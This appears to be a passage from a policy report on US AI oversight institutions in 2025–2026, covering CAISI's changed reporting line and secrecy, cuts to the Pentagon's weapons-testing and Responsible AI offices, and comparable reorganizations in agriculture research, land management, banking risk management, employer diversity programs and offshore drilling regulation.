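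By July, the White House had also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing security flaws, without naming CAISI among the agencies involved. In October it announced the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, where they also agreed to a voluntary accord.

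### A reporting line that moved without an announcement

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the report, Lutnick had invited both White House officials to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

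If the report is right, CAISI's reporting line changed in about April 2026, the month the White House removed Burns. Other evidence is consistent with the report. Cairncross helped order the pause in publishing in June, and Budd addressed his letter about the pause to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and they may describe different stages of the same change.

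The change could help the center because staff who work near the president's advisers can warn them quickly. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the move might bring more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. The pause in publishing supports the critics more, because White House officials used their influence to reduce what the center told the public, though no one has reported that they changed a finding.

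### What the secret framework hides

The administration finished its framework for early access in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress describes finishing the framework as the last step the June order required. The pause in CAISI's reports was supposed to last only while officials carried out the order, but the Associated Press found the center still not reporting on some AI systems in November.

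Without the framework, an outsider cannot judge whether CAISI matters. Its testers might have found the danger that led to the export controls, advised against the controls and been overruled, or learned of them only once they were public. The public record would be the same in all three cases. The framework might show which is most likely by stating who tests a model, who receives the results and who decides. It would also show which models the government covers, and so what share of them it examines.

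The secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic when it imposed the controls. Hacking ability like Mythos's could justify the controls under any president, as the Center for American Progress concedes. But a published threshold would let others check whether the government holds companies it likes to the same standard. Axios' *AI+ Government* in June called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that such contradictions, and cuts to agencies, undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

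Developers also lacked a standard to build safeguards to. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank more sympathetic to the administration's aims, argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what requirements a model had to meet before release. The August framework may have solved this problem for the companies that have seen it.

A government has good reasons to keep parts of such a system secret. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Officials may also want to hide the weaknesses they have found from attackers. But neither reason justifies hiding the names of the responsible agencies, the deadline for a decision or a company's right to challenge that decision.

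### Whether the renaming was cosmetic

Those who saw the June 2025 change as cosmetic had good evidence from the start. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". An early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities and called it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. The evidence on testing also supports this view. CAISI kept its agreements and its interagency group and gained more access to models, and it lost no decision rights because it had none.

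The case that the change was real rests on CAISI's new mandate and its publications. The institute had set out to reduce risks together with allied governments, but CAISI was ordered to resist those governments' regulations. Its public evaluations of named models also shifted from American systems to Chinese ones. The shift in evaluations matters more for oversight, because customers and legislators lost an independent view of the models that most Americans use. The companies may have contributed to that shift along with the new mandate, since a developer can more easily share an unreleased model if the results stay confidential.

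The 2026 changes to CAISI's reporting line, leadership and publishing are more serious, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the renaming. They came at least ten months after it, and CAISI's name and mandate had not changed in the meantime. The old institute would have been just as vulnerable to such changes, because it too depended on the executive branch and had no permanent place in law.

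In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law, authorize $20 million a year for it through 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the money "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on the number of critical technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

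## Government offices that were moved or cut

CAISI's supporters want Congress to write the center into law. Congress established the Pentagon's weapons-testing office by law in 1983, but the office lost most of its staff in 2025, even though its name and legal duties stayed the same.

Moving an office can weaken it almost as much as cutting it. A move within the organization changes whom the office reports to, as when the Pentagon put its AI office under its research chief in August 2025. A move to another city may leave reporting lines unchanged, but it makes employees choose between relocating and leaving their jobs. Two relocations from 2019 are unusually well documented because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects on staff and their work.

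### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The office oversees operational tests, in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which show what a weapon can destroy or survive. Each of its action officers follows particular weapons programs and assesses the test results. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, not to the officials buying the weapon.

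Realistic testing before battle is especially important for weapons that use AI, because a system that recognizes targets in its developer's images may fail in smoke or against disguised vehicles. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute saw the cuts to the office as a signal for "much faster AI adoption without the rigorous processes" of earlier decades.

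Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in a May 27, 2025 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). According to the memo, an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. In August 2025 the Pentagon cited the same review to Senator Elizabeth Warren but supplied no analysis, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2025). A year later, Warren and other lawmakers were still asking for the analysis.

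Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the Pentagon testing office's original staff at 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians at the time of the order. In both accounts, Hegseth cut the number to 30, a reduction of between 63% and 76%. The office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025. By January 2026 the cyber unit had 9 of its former 10 posts, but the land warfare unit had only 5 of 19.

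### What the test office still covers

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is the main evidence on how the cuts affected oversight. Between January and June 2026, GAO auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order, interviewed Pentagon officials, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit whose analysts support the test office.

The office's oversight list included between 237 and 266 weapons programs from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found several reasons for the removals, including completed tests, canceled or merged programs, and the office's judgment that some programs no longer needed its oversight. But programs finish or get canceled every year, and the list had not shrunk like this before. The timing also suggests a deliberate cut. Warren's office says that the Pentagon sent it a list of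 251 programs in August 2025 and removed 94 from the public version two days later. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the Army's new rifle was among the programs dropped.

The shorter list of programs did not make up for the lost staff. The office had about 2.1 programs for every authorized civilian post before the order and about 3.8 after the partial recovery. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, often in areas they did not know well, such as electronic warfare.

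The office's oversight was thinnest for the weapons the Pentagon wanted to field fastest. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of the "middle tier of acquisition", a process that fields weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The law does not explicitly require the office to cover them, so they are easy to drop when staff are short. Action officers worried that the military services could use the fast process to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

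Besides cutting staff, Hegseth's order ended contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses had managed the raw test data, so action officers had trouble getting it for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when they dealt with the services. Action officers without supervisory rank took over those roles in addition to their own work. They have less standing to tell a general that a weapon failed, regardless of the office's written mandate.

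GAO acknowledges that the reorganization streamlined some processes. It reports a higher risk of "undocumented operational shortfalls" but no case of a weapon reaching troops with a hidden flaw. Part of the evidence comes from action officers, who have a personal stake in the office's size. But a year is a short time for flaws to appear, and the Pentagon cut the people who would normally document them. GAO's counts also don't separate weapons that use AI from the rest.

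The test office has also become harder for the public to judge. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected its testing. Congress responded with a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director's duties. The lawmakers say the Pentagon is not complying, which suggests that a legal mandate does much more to keep an office open than to keep it able to do its work.

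### The Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is only partly an oversight body. The Pentagon formed it in late 2021 by merging several technology groups, mainly to spread the use of data and AI. It is also responsible for "Responsible AI", the department's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A CDAO (2025) organization chart shows a Responsible AI unit under the policy deputy and a separate unit for assurance, which covers testing and evaluation.

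On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary of Defense Stephen Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had reported directly to him, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* reports that the aim was to connect research with use in the field and speed up delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". It noted that the Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon technology group, had also once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, and that officials reportedly thought this had "impeded its influence". Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

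The AI office's principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, disagreed. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI "more prominent" and freed the office from some administrative work. Mapes has an obvious reason to defend his own department's decision, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) partly supports him. It requires monthly progress reports on major AI projects to both the under secretary and the deputy secretary. Any part of the department that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days.

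This access is meant to speed up adoption. The strategy lists "test and evaluation" among the blockers to eliminate and tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Michael is to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law. The Responsible AI staff therefore work under an official whose board can waive the rules they write. Under the old arrangement, they could have appealed to the deputy secretary without going through that official.

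The Pentagon kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning, at least in its main strategy. The strategy's one passage on the subject bans models with ideological "tuning" and requires models without usage restrictions that would limit lawful military work. Defense One (2026) noted that the document does not mention the ethical use of AI. The US AI institute, by contrast, was renamed but continued most of its testing.

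### Responsible AI work before and after the move

Several of the program's problems began before the move. The Responsible AI Working Council, which coordinates this work across the department and still has no charter, stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025, the month of the move. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Staff from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that the council could have helped with.

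Experienced people had also been leaving for months. In May 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* described an "exodus" of leaders and technical staff, some through the administration's resignation programs and some by choice. Officials had heard that the office might be merged with others, and that prospect may have driven people out before any reorganization happened. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) reported that Douglas Matty, who had become chief in April 2025, left in December. Michael later said he was on a "recruiting binge" to rebuild the office.

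The new hiring had done little for Responsible AI by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) also reports, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, that the office had by then filled 3 of the program's 10 authorized posts. The department counted 378 uses of AI at the time. Individual branches do much of the checking themselves, but three people could hardly have examined even the riskiest uses closely. Without a staffing figure from before the move, outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven vacancies the move caused.

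The assurance work is harder to trace. CDAO's *Leadership*, a 2026 list of the office's leaders, includes no head of Responsible AI or assurance, though those units may still exist at a lower level. David Jin, a former head of AI assessment and assurance, is listed as in charge of delivering AI tools to the department's workforce, and the policy deputy's stated job is to drive adoption. Someone who has tested AI systems may well choose safer tools, but the reassignment moved Jin into the work that testers are supposed to check.

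GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) recommended that the AI office define the council's duties and meeting schedule and deal with the program's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations. Carrying them out would restore some capacity but would not change who can waive the program's rules.

### Two agencies sent to Kansas City

The Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service studies food and farming, and its National Institute of Food and Agriculture distributes research grants. In October 2019, the department moved most of their positions from Washington to Kansas City, Missouri. It said this would save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years. According to KCUR's *These research agencies still haven’t recovered after they were forced to move* (2021), the administration turned to relocation after Congress refused to make deep cuts to the agencies.

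GAO reviewed the move twice. The first review, published in April 2022, examined the department's economic case, including its contractor's analysis. A GAO official said in KORN Radio's *GAO study questions relocation of USDA research agencies to KC* that the department had left out the potential costs of losing staff and disrupting work. The second review, *Agency Relocations* (2022), tracked workforce size and productivity after the move and compared the department's planning with leading practices for reforming agencies.

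Two USDA agencies lost more than half of their staff after moving to Kansas City, according to Government Executive's *Although USDA Agencies that Relocated to Kansas City Have Recovered from Staff* (2023). The Economic Research Service published fewer than half as many journal articles as before, and the other agency, which awards grants, took longer to process applications. By fall 2021, two years after the move, the agencies' size and productivity had "largely recovered". But most employees were new and had less experience at the agencies than the people they replaced, as Agri-Pulse's *USDA needs to plan better for agency relocations, GAO says* also reports. At one agency, the share of staff who were Black fell from 47% to 19%.

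These figures compare each agency with its own past, so they cannot fully separate the effects of the move from those of other events. The pandemic, for example, began a few months after the move and disrupted research everywhere. But it does not explain why half the staff left, because the relocation had already forced them to decide whether to move or leave the agency. The number of articles also fell by about the same proportion as the number of staff, as one would expect if the departures caused the drop.

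### The land bureau's move to Colorado

In July 2019 the Bureau of Land Management announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. The bureau argued, reasonably, that the move would put managers closer to the federal land it manages, 99% of which is in 12 western states. It notified staff in September and gave them until December 12 to accept or decline the move.

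GAO's first review, in 2020, assessed how the bureau had planned and managed the change. Citing the review, the Associated Press (2020) reported that about 170 employees had received relocation notices, of whom 90 accepted and 81 declined or left. About 130 positions were already vacant when the bureau announced the move.

In the second review, *Bureau of Land Management* (2021), GAO examined vacancies and asked staff how they affected their work. Headquarters vacancies had risen by about 169%. Staff said the loss of key decision makers had delayed new policy and left existing guidance unclear. This evidence is weaker than a count of journal articles because it relies on employees' impressions, but such delays are to be expected when senior posts are empty.

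In November 2021, the bureau still had vacancies from the move and no long-term plan to fill them, according to Government Executive's *Land Management Agency Still Facing Vacancies From Headquarters Move After Workers Fled* (2021). By then a new administration had decided to return the headquarters to Washington and keep a western office in Colorado. The bureau's new leaders had a political reason to blame their predecessors, but the figures support their view that the move had driven out many experienced employees.

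### How a move empties an office

These agencies all kept their names and legal mandates when they moved. Their organization charts could even look healthier, with new offices and open positions. But experienced staff left because keeping their jobs meant moving to a new city, which could disrupt a spouse's career or a child's schooling. Those who could most easily find other work, often including the best staff, had the least reason to move.

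New employees can fill the posts fairly quickly, but they do not know why an old rule exists, which data are unreliable or whom to call when a file is missing. If enough colleagues have left, nobody can tell them. The Agriculture Department's agencies regained most of their output in two years, but their staff still had far less experience than before. The budget and headcount alone would not have shown that loss in 2021.

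Raúl Grijalva, who chaired the House committee overseeing the land bureau, accused the administration of trying to drive out staff, while a bureau spokeswoman called the relocation "commonsense". The move could have emptied the headquarters just as thoroughly even if the administration sincerely wanted to bring managers closer to the land.

### How far this applies to AI offices

AI offices should be even more vulnerable to this loss because they have few specialists, and companies can offer those specialists much higher pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon needs AI talent* argues that the pay gap discourages people from joining the government and speeds up mid-career departures. Each departure also removes a larger share of a small staff. If one of the Pentagon's three Responsible AI employees left, the program would lose a third of its filled posts. The US AI institute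 and OpenAI's safety teams have also lost staff during their upheavals.

The comparison with OpenAI calls for caution because its researchers did not have to change cities. A new manager or a merged team disrupts a specialist's life much less than a move to Kansas City, so it would be surprising if more than 50% of staff left after an ordinary change of reporting line. When AI staff do leave in such numbers, disagreements with leaders, better offers or fear of further cuts are more likely causes than the new reporting structure, and the staff might have left even if the old structure had stayed in place.

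Long service may also matter less in AI, because a method for testing models can become outdated within a year or two, while an agricultural economist's knowledge of a data series stays useful for decades. A recruit from a leading laboratory might know more about the newest models than the tester who left. But an office that needs two years to rebuild could miss several generations of models.

AI specialists who leave can also keep doing similar work elsewhere, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic. The field then loses less expertise than the office does, but the company or department they left still has fewer people who can examine its systems.

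GAO could measure the damage at the two research agencies by counting their articles and grants. A count of an oversight body's reviews might not show a similar loss, so an outsider would also need to know how long the reviewers had worked there and how often they found serious problems before and after the move. The Pentagon publishes neither figure for its Responsible AI staff.

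## Reorganizations in banking, employment and offshore drilling

AI oversight bodies lack the long, comparable records that researchers need to measure the effect of a reorganization, but banks, employers and the US offshore drilling regulator have much better ones. Researchers have used these to study whether powerful risk officers reduce a bank's losses, whether making someone responsible for a goal helps an employer reach it, and whether splitting a regulator improves its work. The studies of banks and employers compare outcomes across many organizations. The audits of the drilling regulator follow one organization and mostly measure its capacity and output, but they give more detail on why a reorganization fell short.

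### An index of risk managers' strength

Traders and bank executives can earn large bonuses by taking risks that seldom go wrong but cost a great deal when they do. Banks employ risk managers to restrain them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether banks with stronger risk managers lost less. It also considers the possibility, close to Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, that banks appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" while traders and executives keep the real power.

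The study covers 72 publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The researchers used company filings to record six facts about each company for each year from 1994 to 2009, covering the chief risk officer, who manages risk across the whole company, and the board committee that oversees risk.

| Part of the index | Across all companies and years | Nearest of the eight signs |
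|---|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer | 80.6% | None, since this is only structure |
| The risk officer ranks as an executive officer | 40.2% | Reporting line |
| The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% | Decision right, indirectly |
| The risk officer's pay, without stock awards, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% on average | Decision right, indirectly |
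| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% | Resources |
| The risk committee met more often than the average committee that year | 43.9% | Resources |

The researchers combined the six features into one Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum capturing as much of the variation in all six as possible. They therefore did not have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights reflect how the features vary together, not how well each one restrains risk.

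The index treats pay as a measure of power. Companies disclose the pay of only their five top earners, so for risk officers outside that group the index uses an assumed figure slightly below the fifth-highest pay. The index also does not measure whether risk officers used their power, because company filings do not record whether one ever stopped a trade.

Of the banks studied, 40% had a risk officer in 1994 and all had one by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. Yet in 2009 only 43.5% had a risk officer among their five highest-paid executives.

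### What the index predicted

The main outcome was "tail risk", the average daily loss on a company's stock over its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the study.

Ellul and Yerramilli averaged each company's index for 2005 and 2006 and compared it with results in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Companies whose index was one standard deviation higher had 10.64% lower tail risk. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. The researchers warned against relying on the exact size of these estimates, because the comparison could not account for every difference between banks.

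The link with tail risk also held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For an average company, that would mean losing 4.1% to 4.4% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%. The difference is modest, but it could matter to a bank with little capital to spare.

It is less clear how the stronger banks avoided losses. They seemed at first to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but that difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the largest banks' disproportionate holdings.

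Analyzing the risk officer and the board's risk committee separately did not identify one decisive feature either. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced, active risk committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a well-paid risk officer. In comparisons of each company with itself over time, neither feature alone had a statistically significant link with tail risk, though the full index did.

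### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

These results are correlations. A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous investments and appoint a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer would deserve little of the credit. Conversely, a bank planning to take large risks might hire a strong risk officer to manage them.

Ellul and Yerramilli studied how banks responded to Russia's financial crisis of 1998. Banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk management than others over the next 11 years, and they did not strengthen it more than the others did. The researchers took this as a sign that banks have fairly fixed cultures, some cautious and some aggressive. The finding also suggests that a painful loss is not enough to make an organization improve its oversight.

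Comparing each company with itself over time removes the influence of a fixed culture, which cannot explain changes in the company's risk. The link between the index and lower tail risk held in this comparison. But the comparison does not account for changes in a company's appetite for risk, such as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

To address this, the researchers looked for changes in the index that did not come from a bank's own appetite for risk. Risk management strengthened across the industry between 1998 and 2000, by amounts that varied with bank size. The researchers predicted each bank's later index from the average increase at other banks of similar size, and found that higher predicted values were also associated with lower tail risk.

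This method works only if the changes at similar banks affected a bank's risk through its risk management alone. That is doubtful, because a 1999 law also let banks expand into new businesses, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways. The study concludes that its results cannot come entirely from changing appetites for risk, but concedes that the two explanations are "very difficult to empirically distinguish".

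### A law that required risk committees

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided a better test because it forced some banks to adopt these structures whether or not they were cautious. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on* (2023), publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board-level risk committee by July 2015. Banks with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

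Naveen Daniel of Drexel University and coauthors used these thresholds in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024). They compared changes in risk at banks that adopted the structures with changes at other banks over the same years. They also compared banks just above a threshold with banks just below it, which should be alike in most other ways. Neither comparison produced evidence that a risk committee or a risk officer changed a bank's risk.

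Drexel LeBow's summary, *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), states that the requirement "has no impact on bank risk", which is stronger than the published finding. Only a limited number of banks lie near each threshold, so a small effect could go undetected. The years after 2010 also had no crisis like that of 2008, in which strong risk management would have mattered most.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Dodd-Frank required banks to have a risk committee and a risk officer, while the earlier index also measured the officer's rank and pay and the committee's experience and activity. A bank can comply with such a law by appointing someone whom traders ignore. On this reading, a law requiring every AI developer to appoint a head of safety might change little unless that person also had standing in the company. But the earlier result could also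 have come from cautious banks choosing strong officers. Researchers could test this with a case in which something other than a bank's own choice raised its risk officer's standing.

### Responsibility and training at 708 workplaces

Many US employers have tried to increase the number of women and Black people in management. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), compared the results of three approaches at 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002:

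- Some employers made someone responsible for progress, through a plan with goals, a committee or dedicated staff.
- Some tried to reduce managers' bias, through training or by including diversity in managers' performance reviews.
- Some tried to reduce the isolation of women and minority workers, through mentoring and networking programs.

Employers report the makeup of their workforces to the federal government. The researchers combined these reports with a survey of when each workplace adopted each program, to see how the composition of management changed afterwards. They compared each workplace with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences between workplaces, such as industry or region.

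Making someone responsible produced the broadest gains, raising the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and training and performance reviews were the least effective. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) quotes Kalev as saying that "people think the solution is just to reverse the cause", for example by training managers out of their prejudices. Such a remedy can fail even when the problem has been diagnosed correctly.

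Training, performance reviews, mentoring and networking all worked better where an employer had also made someone responsible. One plausible reason is that a committee or full-time specialist can check whether departments use what they learned. Managers may also watch their own biases more closely if they expect someone to review their decisions.

Of the eight signs, the study comes closest to testing resources and follow-up of findings, because a person responsible for the work has time to do it and a reason to check whether it succeeds. The study is also relevant to outside verification, since employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, who typically put a manager in charge of compliance, got more from some of their programs. It did not compare committees that could block a promotion with committees that could only advise, so it does not test decision rights.

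Employers chose their own programs, so these results are correlations too. A new chief executive who cared about diversity might have created a committee and promoted more women in the same year, and comparing the workplace with its own past would not separate the committee's effect from the executive's. The survey also relied on respondents to know when programs had started, sometimes many years earlier.

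The result is still relevant to companies that disperse their AI safety staff. Microsoft made a vice president in each product group accountable for following its AI rules, while Meta has not said who, if anyone, became accountable for the work of its former Responsible AI team. On this evidence, training product teams in safety would probably achieve less at a company where nobody is accountable for the outcome. But women in management are easy to count, and AI developers have no equally clear measure of a safety manager's success.

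### Splitting the offshore drilling regulator

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for oil in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. At the time, one agency, the Minerals Management Service, managed offshore oil development, collected the revenue and regulated safety. Investigators found that its emphasis on development might have come at the expense of the environment. Some environmental staff told them that managers had changed or played down findings of possible harm in order to speed up drilling.

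The Interior Department responded by moving the agency's revenue collection to a separate office and, in October 2011, splitting the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases areas for drilling, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspects rigs and enforces the rules. Two years later the safety bureau began reorganizing its own investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement.

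GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that neither reorganization had fixed weaknesses that investigators identified after the spill. Auditors spent about a year examining the safety bureau's policies and plans and interviewing officials at headquarters and in all three regions. They had no comparison group and did not estimate whether accidents had become rarer, so the audit shows what the bureau could do and what it did, but not how many accidents it prevented.

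The bureau already had strong decision rights. Its inspectors could shut down a piece of equipment or an entire facility, and it could fine companies up to $40,000 a day for each violation. But it lacked clear criteria for using these powers. Officials told the auditors that similar violations could lead to different penalties, even within one region.

### Old procedures and empty posts

The safety bureau still investigated accidents under guidance written between 2003 and 2010, which lacked detailed requirements for planning investigations, gathering evidence and checking quality. In 2016, one policy still assigned the search for accident trends to an Accident Investigation Board created in 2009, although officials said the board had never produced a report and had stopped operating after the spill.

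A new investigations unit, created two months after the explosion to strengthen oversight, was of unclear value. It kept case files on paper, and its rules contradicted other bureau policies on who chose the members of accident panels. Since August 2013 it had taken part in five panel investigations, all of which exceeded the eight-month target. Some officials thought its investigators' law enforcement backgrounds made companies less willing to speak openly about the causes of accidents, which would have reduced the bureau's access to information.

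The bureau also undid one of its main reforms. In 2011 it had made regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters instead of to regional managers, to give environmental concerns more weight. A February 2015 memo from the deputy director reversed this. GAO found no analysis behind the decision, and the division's own chief told GAO he did not know why it was made. The Interior Department replied that reporting to headquarters had slowed the correction of some problems, but GAO said the bureau had given it no evidence of this.

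A lack of money was not the main obstacle. The bureau had about $7.1 million in unspent environmental money at the end of fiscal 2015, yet 9 of its 30 funded environmental posts were empty that November. In the Gulf of Mexico region, 8 of 22 posts were vacant because the deputy director had not authorized hiring. In fiscal 2014, the Gulf region met less than 33% of its target for checking companies' documents and less than 1% of its target for on-site environmental checks. A budget figure would have greatly overstated the bureau's resources.

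The reorganization also took attention away from routine oversight work. The law required the bureau to review its maximum fine every three years, but it went nearly five years without doing so. The deputy director told the auditors that the restructuring had a higher priority. The late review found that no increase was due, so the delay probably did little harm.

These findings concern reporting lines, resources, the share of activity examined and the follow-up of earlier findings. They show that splitting the old agency left many of its procedures in place. The split may still have helped, but nobody knows how a single agency would have performed after the spill.

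### A decade of repairs and another merger

In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High-Risk List, which identifies government programs that need major reform. In another report that year, GAO put much of the blame on the bureau's leaders and warned that their internal reforms were unlikely to succeed unless the Interior Department supervised them more closely.

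For example, the bureau began planning in 2012 to focus inspections on the most dangerous facilities, but it halted a trial in 2016, partly because its method of rating facilities was not useful enough. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff* reports officials' complaint that headquarters had not made good use of experienced regional employees. As with the relocated research agencies, knowledge that doesn't appear on an organization chart made a large difference.

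An independent academy that reviewed the safety bureau nevertheless supported keeping it separate, according to Petroleum News. The academy also noted that the leasing and safety bureaus still depended on each other and needed a way to settle disagreements.

Most of the documented fixes came later. GAO eventually marked all nine of its 2016 recommendations as implemented, based on actions taken between 2016 and 2021. The bureau issued new policies and procedures in 2017 and 2018 and approved five new environmental posts in 2020. 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* says a program of more than 180 actions under director Scott Angelle helped get the restructuring removed from the High-Risk List in 2021.

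This timing suggests that repeated outside audits and a director's attention did more to improve the bureau than the original split. But the bureau had to exist before anyone could improve it, and a single case cannot separate the effects of audits from those of new leadership. A closed recommendation can also reflect less change than it appears to. The auditors had asked for an analysis of the risks of the environmental reporting line, so the bureau could satisfy them without restoring the 2011 arrangement.

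Some of the work had weakened again by November 2026, when GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* reported that the rules for companies' oil spill response plans still dated from 1997. The bureau had been trying to update them since shortly after its creation, but by May 2026 its proposal had stalled inside the Interior Department. The bureau had met its yearly target for certain unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years, and it had carried out fewer oversight activities since 2019. Officials cited smaller staffs and different priorities, but also fewer plans that needed oversight.

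The Interior Department has reversed the split. In April 2026 it said combining the leasing and safety bureaus would increase efficiency and speed up drilling permits, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The department's July order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, lists safety first among the new agency's purposes.

Critics see the merger as a return to the arrangement that preceded the spill. Senior lawmakers feared it would weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*), and former investigators had similar concerns (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). It is too early to measure the effect, but the history since 2011 suggests watching whether inspectors keep their posts, procedures and targets, and whether leasing managers can overrule them.

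### Why AI companies cannot yet be studied this way

Researchers had 72 bank holding companies and 708 workplaces to compare, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Suppose there were six, and the three with strong oversight bodies each had fewer incidents than any of the three with weak ones. That result would occur by chance 1 time in 20 even if oversight made no difference. It would therefore be only modest evidence that strong oversight reduces incidents, and real data are seldom that clear.

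Companies above and below a legal threshold can provide a better comparison, as banks did under Dodd-Frank. But a threshold for frontier AI would have too few developers on either side for a useful comparison.

Limited disclosure is a separate obstacle. Banks publish the rank of their risk officers, employers report their workforces to the government, and federal auditors can question a regulator's staff and read its internal plans. AI companies publish much less about their oversight bodies, and each chooses what to count. For example, Microsoft gives yearly totals of its reviews, while OpenAI has not said how many models its safety committee has examined.

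Outcomes are also harder to compare in AI than in banking. The stock market prices every listed bank each trading day, but AI incidents are rare. Because better monitoring finds more of them, a study that counted disclosed incidents could rank the most careful developer last.

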